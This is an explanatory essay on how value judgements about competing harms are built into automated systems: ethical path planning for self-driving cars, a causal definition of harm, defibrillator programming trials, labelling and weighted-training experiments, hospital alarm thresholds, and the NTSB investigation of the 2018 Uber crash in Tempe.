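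Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object more generally that even if a simulator accurately predicts one driving program's crash rate, a new program may confuse human drivers by doing something odd that the simulator does not model. Geisslinger's risk estimates allow for uncertainty about where other road users will move, but not about whether the car has recognised them correctly. Recognition was a problem in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, discussed with the crash investigations below. The simulation results are therefore better evidence of how the principles differ under the same conditions than of how many people a real car would injure.

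### Where the weights come from

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner soon after it appeared. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. Paths P and Q above show such a conflict. A weighted sum always produces an answer, but nothing in it justifies counting equality a third as much as total risk, or twice as much.

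Geisslinger and colleagues offer equal weights only as an example and leave both the weights and the risk limit open. They think both should come from a social consensus among all road users, and might differ between countries, cultures or even individuals. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the weights and the limit to be justified later. Because the code is public, anyone can change the weights and see the effect.

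The survey in the dissertation was a first attempt to supply one. Geisslinger asked people to choose between distributions of risk without knowing which road user they would be, and inferred their weights from the answers of 247 participants. The average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off and 11.7% for equality. The car would take path P under these weights and path Q under equal weights. Most participants were young men, many of them German, and they disagreed widely. Geisslinger points out that the average is a compromise rather than a consensus, because nobody asked the participants whether they could accept it.

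Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that Geisslinger's planner weighs risks estimated only from the car's point of view, although two road users can face very different risks in the same encounter. For example, another driver may not have seen the car in their blind spot. They simulated 683 scenarios in which the car minimised its own risk, the risk from the other road users' perspectives, or the average of the two. Minimising the average instead of its own risk raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the others' risk gave the highest overall risk, because the car took on so much itself.

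In one merging scenario, the automated car took a narrow gap when other road users could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. But the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, since models of how people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. The approach also adds a value judgement that perceived risk should count. Tolksdorf and colleagues mention a driver who feels unsafe when a car cuts in, even though the manoeuvre is objectively safe. If a planner gives weight to that driver's estimate of the risk, it may accept a little more physical danger elsewhere to avoid alarming someone.

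### Harm and lower utility

All these planners treat harm as a quantity to minimise. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define what it means for an action to harm someone. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person, and choose a default utility, which represents what the person could properly expect. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

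1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. Taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have left the person even worse off.

In the main example, an automated car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. The automated car will hit it within 8 seconds, but its design allows the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It therefore doesn't alert him and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more severely. Suppose the utility is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if the automated car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, and the default utility is 1.

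The first condition holds, because 0.5 is below 1. To test the second, Beckers and colleagues change the action while holding some of the other facts fixed. One of these facts is that the car did not hit the stationary car. If that stays fixed and the car doesn't steer into the fence, Bob is unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him. But the harm was not strict, since doing nothing would in fact have led to the worse crash. The manufacturer can therefore admit that its car harmed Bob and still argue that steering into the fence was right.

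Bob might answer that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes this option and he is right about his driving, the harm was strict. The two sides disagree about which actions were available, and the definition makes this clear without settling the dispute. The designers had ruled out an alert by assuming that drivers need 10 seconds.

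Someone can end up with lower utility without being harmed. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but Batman has not harmed him, because Robin had no claim to the clubs. Harm can also occur without a loss of utility. Beckers and colleagues imagine a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The drone harmed the refugees, even though they are no worse off than they would have been without the bombing. A cost function that only compares outcomes would assign a cost to keeping the golf clubs and none to the bombing.

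The choice of default is a value judgement, and Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for making it. They describe a patient who dies after an automated system overlooks a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares the death with what a human doctor would have achieved, while the hospital points out that the system is more accurate overall. The hospital may have chosen the better policy and still have harmed this patient. Beckers and colleagues also doubt that adding up individual harms, weighted by their probabilities, is always the right way to compare options that affect many people. Minimising total risk, which has the largest weight in Geisslinger's survey, relies on this kind of sum.

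### Rules, weights and limits in conflict

Geisslinger tested a case in which a car is stuck behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. With a weighted cost function alone, the car overtakes because the lost speed outweighs the risk. A limit of 1 in 10 million on acceptable risk keeps it behind the scooter. RSS has a similar effect, since its minimum distances do not shrink as the delay grows. Under a weighted sum, enough delay to other people can justify almost any risk to the scooter rider, and rules and limits prevent this.

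In an emergency, rules and limits can leave the car without an acceptable option. Geisslinger's limit then no longer applies, and the car chooses a path using the weights. An absolute limit, like the infinite penalty that the ACAS X team put on a second reversal, would rule out every path if all of them exceeded it. Some RSS requirements take priority over others. Mobileye explains on its *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page that a car must cross a lane line to avoid an object if it can do so without causing another collision. But that rule doesn't determine which crash to choose if the car must hit either a pedestrian ahead or a cyclist beside it. Weighting the estimated risks does give an answer, although small errors in the estimates may change it.

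Hölzer argues that the default in such cases should be to brake rather than swerve. Philosophers have never agreed on why redirecting a danger towards someone else is permissible in some cases but not others, and he suggests that designers could stop treating redirection as an option. A braking rule is easy to state and check, and it spares the cyclist, but it also means hitting the pedestrian in cases where swerving would have done much less damage.

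The causal definition of harm does not favour braking either. If the default for both people is to be unhurt, swerving strictly harms the cyclist and braking strictly harms the pedestrian, because each would have been safe if the car had done the other thing. Setting a lower default for a pedestrian who stepped out against a red light would be another judgement about responsibility, much like the discount in Geisslinger's cost function.

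## Controlled experiments on thresholds, labels and training objectives

In Geisslinger's simulations, a stricter limit on risk seemed to increase total harm, probably because the simulated drivers behind a slowing car could not brake. Controlled experiments are less prone to this kind of mistake because researchers change one part of a system and measure what happens to actual patients, labels or trained models. If they assign the versions at random, the groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in results probably comes from the change.

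### How long an implanted defibrillator should wait

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heart and automatically treats dangerously fast rhythms. It can deliver a shock or pacing, which is a burst of weak electrical pulses that may interrupt the rhythm. Two settings largely determine when it acts: the heart rate above which it may treat a rhythm, and how long it waits before treating.

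Doctors used to set both low. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* reports that they thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent sudden death, even though this programming caused more inappropriate shocks. Treatment is inappropriate when the fast rhythm doesn't come from the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers.

The MADIT-RIT trial (Moss, Schuger and colleagues, 2012, *Reduction in inappropriate therapy and mortality through ICD programming*) tested this belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to one of three defibrillator programmes. The patients had received their defibrillators as a precaution, before any life-threatening arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm). The table shows how long each programme waited before treating.

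| Programme | 170–199 beats per minute | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the rate of first inappropriate treatments was 79% lower with the high-rate programme than with the conventional one, and 76% lower with the delayed programme. The death rate was 55% lower with the high-rate programme (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%) and 44% lower with the delayed programme, though the latter result narrowly missed statistical significance.

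Treatments for real ventricular arrhythmias also became less frequent, without an increase in adverse outcomes. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) takes this as a sign that many of the slower arrhythmias stop by themselves. In those cases the conventional programme had detected the arrhythmia correctly but treated it unnecessarily. Cardiologists call such treatment "appropriate" because the term refers to whether the device identified the rhythm correctly, not whether the patient needed help. A hospital that judged the devices only by how well they classified rhythms would have missed the unnecessary treatment.

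Acting quickly had seemed cautious because doctors assumed that an unnecessary shock was unpleasant but a delay could be fatal. The trial changed the evidence behind that judgement. Someone who considers a death a thousand times as bad as an unnecessary shock could reasonably have preferred the conventional programme before the trial and the high-rate one afterwards, without changing that ratio. The doctors may have weighed death against discomfort sensibly but misjudged how often a short wait would kill.

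It is less clear why fewer patients died. The American College of Cardiology calls the results hypothesis-generating and suggests that pacing, which doctors had worried about less than shocks, may also do harm. Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues write in a follow-up analysis, *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, that the cause "remains incompletely evaluated". The trial was designed mainly to count inappropriate treatments, and its confidence interval for deaths is wide enough that the true reduction could be much smaller than 55%. The results also may not apply to people who have already survived a cardiac arrest, for whom delaying treatment could be riskier.

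Other evidence supports waiting. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, a randomised trial that compared a standard detection time with a longer one. The longer time reduced inappropriate shocks without increasing fainting. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220 beats per minute. About 2% of them received inappropriate treatment each year, and the investigators attributed no deaths to the programming. The registry had no randomised comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than either trial.

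In *AHA*, a news report on MADIT-RIT, Stuart quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff. Wilkoff advised doctors to wait for certainty before treating, and openly accepted that this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" in exchange for better survival overall. Stuart also notes that the manufacturer Boston Scientific funded the trial.

Programming guidance has since moved the same way. According to *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, devices in a Japanese registry generally began treatment at a rate between 150 and 170 beats per minute. After MADIT-RIT, the recommended programme was to wait 60 seconds before treating rhythms from 170 beats per minute, or only to monitor them, and to treat promptly above a limit set between 200 and 250.

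New guidance doesn't change the settings of defibrillators that are already implanted. "Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming" points out that far more patients have defibrillators programmed before the new evidence than receive their first one each year. Until a clinic reprograms them, these devices continue to apply a trade-off that the doctors who chose it might no longer defend. This is a clear case of what Magnus calls value inertia.

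### Labelling a feature and judging a violation

Douglas argued that pathologists also have to weigh one error against another when they classify borderline slides, but their trade-off, unlike a defibrillator's settings, isn't written down for anyone to inspect. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested a simpler version of this idea by examining whether people label an object differently when asked about a rule rather than a fact.

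The researchers invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features. According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, the dog rule covered animals that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled 2,000 images or texts for each code. One group never saw the rule and only stated whether each of three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a worker reported any of them. The other group read the rule, decided whether the object broke it, and then selected the features that justified the decision. Twenty people from each group labelled each object.

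Since a violation simply meant having one of the features, the two methods should have given the same answer, but people who judged the rule directly found fewer violations. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people who judged the rule were also less likely to report the feature itself. For example, some of them did not consider a dog large enough to ban when people in the other group called it large.

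The two groups' answers differed significantly for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of the meals on which the workers who labelled features disagreed substantially among themselves.

The labels still differed from the direct judgements when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group the setting but not the rule, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. They added this group in case the first had lacked context, since "high skin exposure" might mean one thing at work and another at a party. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the features before the judgement.

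Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people consider mistakes worse in one task than in the other. Wrongly finding a violation could hurt the dog's owner, while wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. By the threshold formula, someone who considers a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation says "yes" only above 67% confidence instead of 50%, and so says "no" in more borderline cases. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure how bad people considered each kind of error.

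The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and compared their predictions with the direct human judgements. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and more often classified acceptable objects as violations. They had learned to reproduce labels that contained more violations, and nothing in the training data indicated that a person applying the rule would have let some of these cases pass. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding errors to 20–40% of the labels or discarding 50–95% of the data.

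This is only indirect evidence about life-critical systems. The rules were fictional, the labels had no consequences for real dogs, and the labellers came from a single online marketplace. The effect could also reverse in medicine. A radiologist who knows that a label will decide whether a patient gets a follow-up scan might call more shadows suspicious, because a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary scan. The study does show that the wording of a labelling task can change the labels enough to alter what a model does.

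Balagopalan and colleagues recommend that developers disclose the question they asked labellers and, for systems that will judge people, collect direct judgements under carefully chosen conditions. But direct judgements mix what the labeller saw with how cautious the labeller was, and a hospital that wants a different degree of caution can't separate the two afterwards.

### Penalties inside the training process

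Developers can also deliberately build a ratio of harms into training, through the penalties described earlier. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach and found that it can fail to help, even when the model is judged by the same ratio. The reason to expect a benefit is that a model trained to treat a missed pneumonia as 99 times as bad as a false alarm should learn whatever matters most for avoiding missed cases.

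Their explanation is that the model has to learn both to tell ill patients from healthy ones and to convert what it has learned into an output. Weighting the penalties gets the conversion right but can make the model worse at telling the patients apart.

Models of this kind usually train on logistic loss, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A confident mistake therefore adds much more to the total than a hesitant one. Suppose the evidence in an X-ray supports a probability $q$ of pneumonia, and training multiplies the penalty by 99 for images that show pneumonia. With only two possible answers, the output that minimises the expected penalty is

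$$\hat p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)} .$$

At $q$ = 1% the output is 50%. A rule that flags every output above 50% therefore flags every patient whose true risk is above 1%, which is the right threshold for a ratio of 99 to 1.

The same formula makes the output nearly constant over most of the range of true probabilities. The output is 99% when the true probability is 50%, and 99.9% when it is 90%. Finding the features that distinguish these patients therefore improves the training objective only slightly.

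A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a model can't yet distinguish between X-rays in a group where half show pneumonia, but more training would let it split them into two equal groups, with pneumonia rates of 10% and 90%. With equal penalties, the split reduces the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. With penalties in a ratio of 99 to 1, scaled to average one, it reduces the loss from 0.056 to 0.039, about a twentieth of the reduction with equal penalties. Since a training algorithm adjusts the model in whatever direction reduces the loss, the unequal penalties give it a much weaker signal. According to Autor and colleagues, scaling up all the penalties doesn't help, because engineers would have to offset it with smaller training steps.

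As a remedy, they tested training with equal penalties and applying the ratio afterwards, by putting the model's probabilities through the formula above. They compared the two methods on chest X-rays, giving one diagnosis at a time 99 times the weight of any other. They trained each model five times, and the table shows the averages. The weighted loss measures the quality of the probabilities, and lower is better. The decision score gives credit for correct classifications, with the same extra weight for the chosen diagnosis, so higher is better.

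| Diagnosis with extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: weights afterwards | Decision score: weights in training | Decision score: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (hazy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

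Applying the weights after training gave a lower loss for every diagnosis than weighted training did, even though weighted training was minimising that same loss. For pneumonia, the loss was 7% lower, and the worst of the five runs beat the best run with weighted training. Applying the weights afterwards also reduced the loss on ordinary photographs, by 27% when the extra weight was on cats.

The decisions improved less than the probabilities. The decision score rose by about 6% for pneumonia but did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration. This is unsurprising, since a better probability changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold. No patient's treatment depended on the results, so the 6% gain can't be converted into lives saved.

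Autor and colleagues also tested models that were trained with equal penalties and whose outputs were left unadjusted. These did significantly worse on the weighted measures than the models with weighted training, so leaving out the harm of errors is not the remedy.

The results don't show that weighted training always fails. Earlier studies of two-class tasks found little difference between the methods, and Autor and colleagues suspect that the problem grows with task complexity. Weighting also strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so they say it might help where the early stages of learning are very easy. Their theory doesn't cover systems that make a series of decisions over time, such as ACAS X, or cases where the patients a system is used on differ from those in its training data.

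Even so, the estimates in these tests were better when the value judgement was kept out of them, a practical advantage that Jeffrey did not claim for separating probability from decision. The separation also leaves each hospital free to apply its own ratio.

In the labelling study, Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people's judgements don't divide neatly into finding facts and applying a rule. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the two are compatible if the label has a settled meaning. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on what the hospital plans to do about it, even when the X-ray is unclear. "Large dog" has no fixed boundary, so where people draw it can depend on the consequences of the answer. Many medical labels fall between these two cases. A developer who wants to separate estimation from valuation therefore has to define the labels precisely first,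 and the definition may itself contain a value judgement, as it did for Douglas's liver slides.

### Alert thresholds in hospitals

Hospital wards would suit a trial like MADIT-RIT, because staff can change the score at which monitoring software calls for help. But large recent trials have mostly compared having a warning system with not having one. The CONCERN trial tested software that estimates risk from nurses' records, across 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Critical Care Reviews describes SCREEN, a 2025 randomised trial of electronic screening for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such trials test the detector, the threshold and the staff's response together, so they can't show whether a higher or lower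 threshold would save more people.

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), an American hospital group, studied alerts at one threshold but did not compare it with another. Its software recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes and notifies an emergency team when the patient enters the highest category. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths fell from 23.1% before the system was introduced to 18.6% afterwards. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, rightly describes this as an association. Nobody assigned the alerts at random, so other changes in care over the same period could explain part of the fall.

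Trials also need to measure alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to respond less when most alarms are false, because it is one of the main ways a low threshold could harm patients. In a randomised trial that monitored 798 patients after surgery, continuous monitoring cut the time patients spent with low blood oxygen by about 30 minutes (Paone, 2026), but ReachMD notes that the investigators could not assess alarm fatigue. Another trial, listed in Veeva's *effect of altered alarm settings on patient adverse events*, did randomise patients to different alarm settings, but its 22 participants were far too few to detect a difference in rare events such as deaths.

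The best large experiment on a hospital threshold concerns a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Healthy women usually have less troponin than healthy men, so a single threshold can miss heart injuries in women. *Sex-Specific Thresholds of High-Sensitivity Troponin in Patients With Suspected Acute Coronary Syndrome* (2019) describes a trial with 48,282 patients in which ten hospitals switched, at different, randomly chosen times, to a new test with thresholds of 16 nanograms per litre for women and 34 for men.

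The change increased the number of women identified with heart injury by 42%, but Cardiovascular Business reports that it did not reduce further heart attacks or deaths from heart disease within a year. This doesn't show that the injuries were unimportant, because a lower threshold helps only if doctors treat the additional patients and the treatment works. The hospitals also adopted a more sensitive test at the same time, so the result doesn't fully isolate the effect of the thresholds. *High-sensitivity cardiac troponin* describes the design of CODE-MI, a trial in 30 hospitals that tests a lower threshold for women more directly.

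HotNews.ro's *Revoluție în diagnosticul infarctului la femei după decenii de subdiagnosticare* reports that four major cardiology organisations have included separate troponin thresholds for women and men in their new definition of a heart attack, and that the definition's supporters want to end decades of missed diagnoses. The organisations did this without waiting for proof that it would reduce deaths. They could defend it even if one-year survival stayed the same, because a correct diagnosis has other uses, such as explaining a patient's symptoms.

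Most other evidence on alert thresholds comes from applying different alarm settings to recorded data. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* analysed more than 150,000 hours of monitoring. Lowering the blood-oxygen threshold from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of the alarms, and adding a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest, for a total reduction of about 97%. This kind of analysis can't show how many patients would have come to harm because a nurse arrived later.

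Some hospitals have moved towards acting sooner. Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues (2025), in *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, defend their hospital's practice of calling the emergency team on a single warning sign. They argue that this brings help faster than the widely used National Early Warning Score, which adds up points from several vital signs and recommends calling the team at seven. Their argument is compatible with the MADIT-RIT findings, because a doctor who arrives unnecessarily can examine the patient and leave, whereas an implanted defibrillator delivers its treatment at once.

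### Weighing the measured outcomes

MADIT-RIT was unusually easy to act on because the high-rate programme led to both fewer inappropriate treatments and fewer deaths. Anyone who considers both outcomes bad should prefer it, however they weigh one against the other. In experiments on alarms, one setting is rarely better on every outcome. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* compares settings for a ward with 24 older patients. Adding a rule that responds to any single severely abnormal vital sign would catch one more deteriorating patient every ten days but add about 14 alarms in that time, 13 of them false. The paper describes the setting without this rule as the best balance, which implies that a missed deterioration is at most 13 times as bad as a false alarm.

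A randomised trial could improve on those figures by measuring how many of the additional patients survive and how much care others lose while nurses answer false alarms. If it found that the rule saved one life a year and took 400 hours of nursing time, the hospital would know the trade-off but would still have to decide whether to use the hours this way.

Trial designers also make value judgements when they choose what to measure. MADIT-RIT's main outcome was inappropriate treatment, and the troponin trial's was further heart attacks and deaths from heart disease within a year. If a threshold mainly affected pain, fear of the next shock or the ability to work, a trial that counted only deaths could show no difference between two settings that patients would find very different to live with.

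## Crash investigations of automated cars

Much of what the public knows about how automated cars act on uncertain detections comes from crash investigations and the filings companies make when they recall software. It would be unethical to run a trial that randomly assigned pedestrians to cars that brake at once or cars that wait for more evidence.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo with the company's experimental driving system, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. This account follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in a 45 mph zone. An Uber employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, at a place without a crosswalk.

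### How the system lost track of her

The system used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown, and inferred a goal from the classification. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it. The system combined the goal with the object's previous positions to predict its path, and changed the car's speed or direction if that path crossed the car's.

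| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
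| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as a new object. Herzberg was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the system usually predicted that she would stay where she was or move along the next lane, and neither prediction would make the car brake.

The system also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. The NTSB's explanations for this are not entirely consistent. In one passage it attributes the failure to the missing crosswalk, while in another it says that the system could recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks and that identifying objects is difficult for any such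 system.

These technical choices also determined who was exposed to the system's mistakes. Treating an unknown object as stationary is a default for unclear evidence, like the defibrillator's default of continuing compressions. Here the default was to keep driving at full speed, which avoided needless slowing but put the risk on anyone who was hard for the software to classify.

The assumption about crosswalks put the risk on people who cross elsewhere. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they encountered such people routinely. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law, and the NTSB lists her crossing, which drugs may have affected, among the factors in the crash. But Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid any pedestrian. Geisslinger's planner gives less weight to the risk of someone who breaks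 a traffic rule, but always counts it. Uber's software could have a harsher effect on such people without anyone having decided to give their risk less weight.

### One second without braking

The system placed Herzberg partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, steering around her was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s² or change its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. This rate of change, called jerk, measures how abruptly braking builds up.

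An emergency triggered "action suppression", in which the system held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The system did not alert the operator when this period began.

Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. This concern is serious because a car that brakes hard at 45 mph for a hazard that isn't there may be hit from behind. A following distance like the one in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would protect against this, but a test car can't make the driver behind keep it. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed hard braking.

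After the second was over, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert, slowed the car gradually and left any harder braking to the operator, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. The NTSB reports no separate reason for this rule. One possible defence is that an object that suddenly appears right in front of a car is more likely to be a sensor error than one the car has tracked for some time. But the rule also made the car brake least in the most dangerous cases. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration of 6.9 m/s², the car could brake hard, but if it required 7.1, the car would only slow gradually.

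The recorded speeds show roughly how these limits affected Herzberg's chances. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Stopping in that distance takes a constant deceleration of about 8.4 m/s², and police found that the car could achieve about 9 m/s² on that road. The brakes could therefore have stopped it just in time if they had reached full force at once, which real brakes can't quite do. Within the software's limits, however, the car could no longer avoid the collision.

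Removing the one-second wait would not have stopped the car in time. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, going from no braking to the deceleration limit of 7 m/s² takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. If the car had started braking immediately within both limits, it would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph at the point of impact, compared with the actual 39 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been between 20 and 25 mph. A car at 23 mph has about a third of the kinetic energy it has at 39 mph. The low jerk limit made braking smoother for the person inside and gave drivers behind more time to react, but it meant the car would hit a person in front of it at a higher speed.

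### The price of waiting

Cooper and Levy (2022) argue in *Fast or Accurate?* that engineers of automated cars can't avoid a trade-off between the speed and accuracy of decisions. A car combines data from many sensors, which may disagree. One camera might already show a pedestrian while another doesn't yet have her in view. Reconciling the data takes time, and the scene changes meanwhile. Cooper and Levy compare this to several photographers assembling one picture of a sky full of moving birds. Photographers who join their pictures hastily may count some birds twice, but careful work takes longer.

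Waiting for more accuracy can itself create danger, so engineers have to decide how much accuracy is enough. Cooper and Levy think regulators can and should examine this choice, as regulators do with similar trade-offs in public health. Cooper and Levy also want cars to record enough data for investigators to tell a deliberate trade-off from a software bug or a broken sensor.

The threshold formula also shows when waiting is worthwhile. If one more second would settle whether a hazard is real, needless braking need only be weighed against the extra harm from braking a second late. If one alarm in ten is real, the car should wait only if needless braking is more than a ninth as bad as that extra harm. If one in a thousand is real, it should wait even if needless braking is only 1/500 as bad. Uber's engineers may have had good reason to wait if their system produced a great many false alarms.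 The NTSB's report doesn't give the false-alarm rate, so readers can't work out from it how the engineers weighed a pedestrian's injury against a needless stop.

This calculation holds only if waiting produces better evidence. In Tempe, the car travelled about 85 metres between first detecting Herzberg and registering an emergency, but the wait added little accuracy because the system repeatedly discarded the positions that would have revealed her path.

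The system could have alerted the operator at the start of that second, or braked lightly while it checked the hazard, rather than braking fully or not at all. An alert would not have endangered anyone behind the car, but too many false alerts might have led operators to ignore them.

### Relying on the operator

Uber expected the operator to watch the road with her hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. Keeping the automated system from braking is much less dangerous if someone attentive is ready to brake. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. But this operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

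The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also blames Uber for poor risk assessment and for not supervising operators effectively. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine becomes more reliable. Every car had a camera facing the operator, so Uber could have checked how attentive its operators were, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who broke its ban on phones.

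About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It said that a new tablet had made it simpler to record events, and that the change let it put more test cars on the road. More testing could make the software safer sooner, but in the meantime no second operator was watching for other road users.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, also found in a track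 test that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. In Volvo's simulation, braking began only 1.4 seconds before the time of the original impact, but slowing the car was usually enough because it gave Herzberg time to walk clear. Uber's system had detected something four seconds before that braking began, but its rules prevented it from using the time.

No authority had to approve these rules, and Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the state's oversight committee met only twice, and one member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation" without making testing much safer. The committee was also making a value judgement, on behalf of everyone who used the roads.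 Uber could revise its braking rule at any time, and pedestrians in Tempe had no way to find out that the rule existed.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed nine months later, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit, and allowed hard braking even when that could only make a crash less severe. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second person back in the car, and installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the operator looks away for several seconds.

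In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms. That finding undermines the case for the one-second wait, but only at low speed. At 45 mph, the system has to react to objects farther away, so needless braking might be more common, and a driver following behind would have more trouble stopping.

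Braking that can't prevent a crash may still spare someone a serious injury. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) cites Waymo's statement that the taxi slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 before contact. Under a rule like Uber's in 2018, it might have hit the child at nearly 17 mph.

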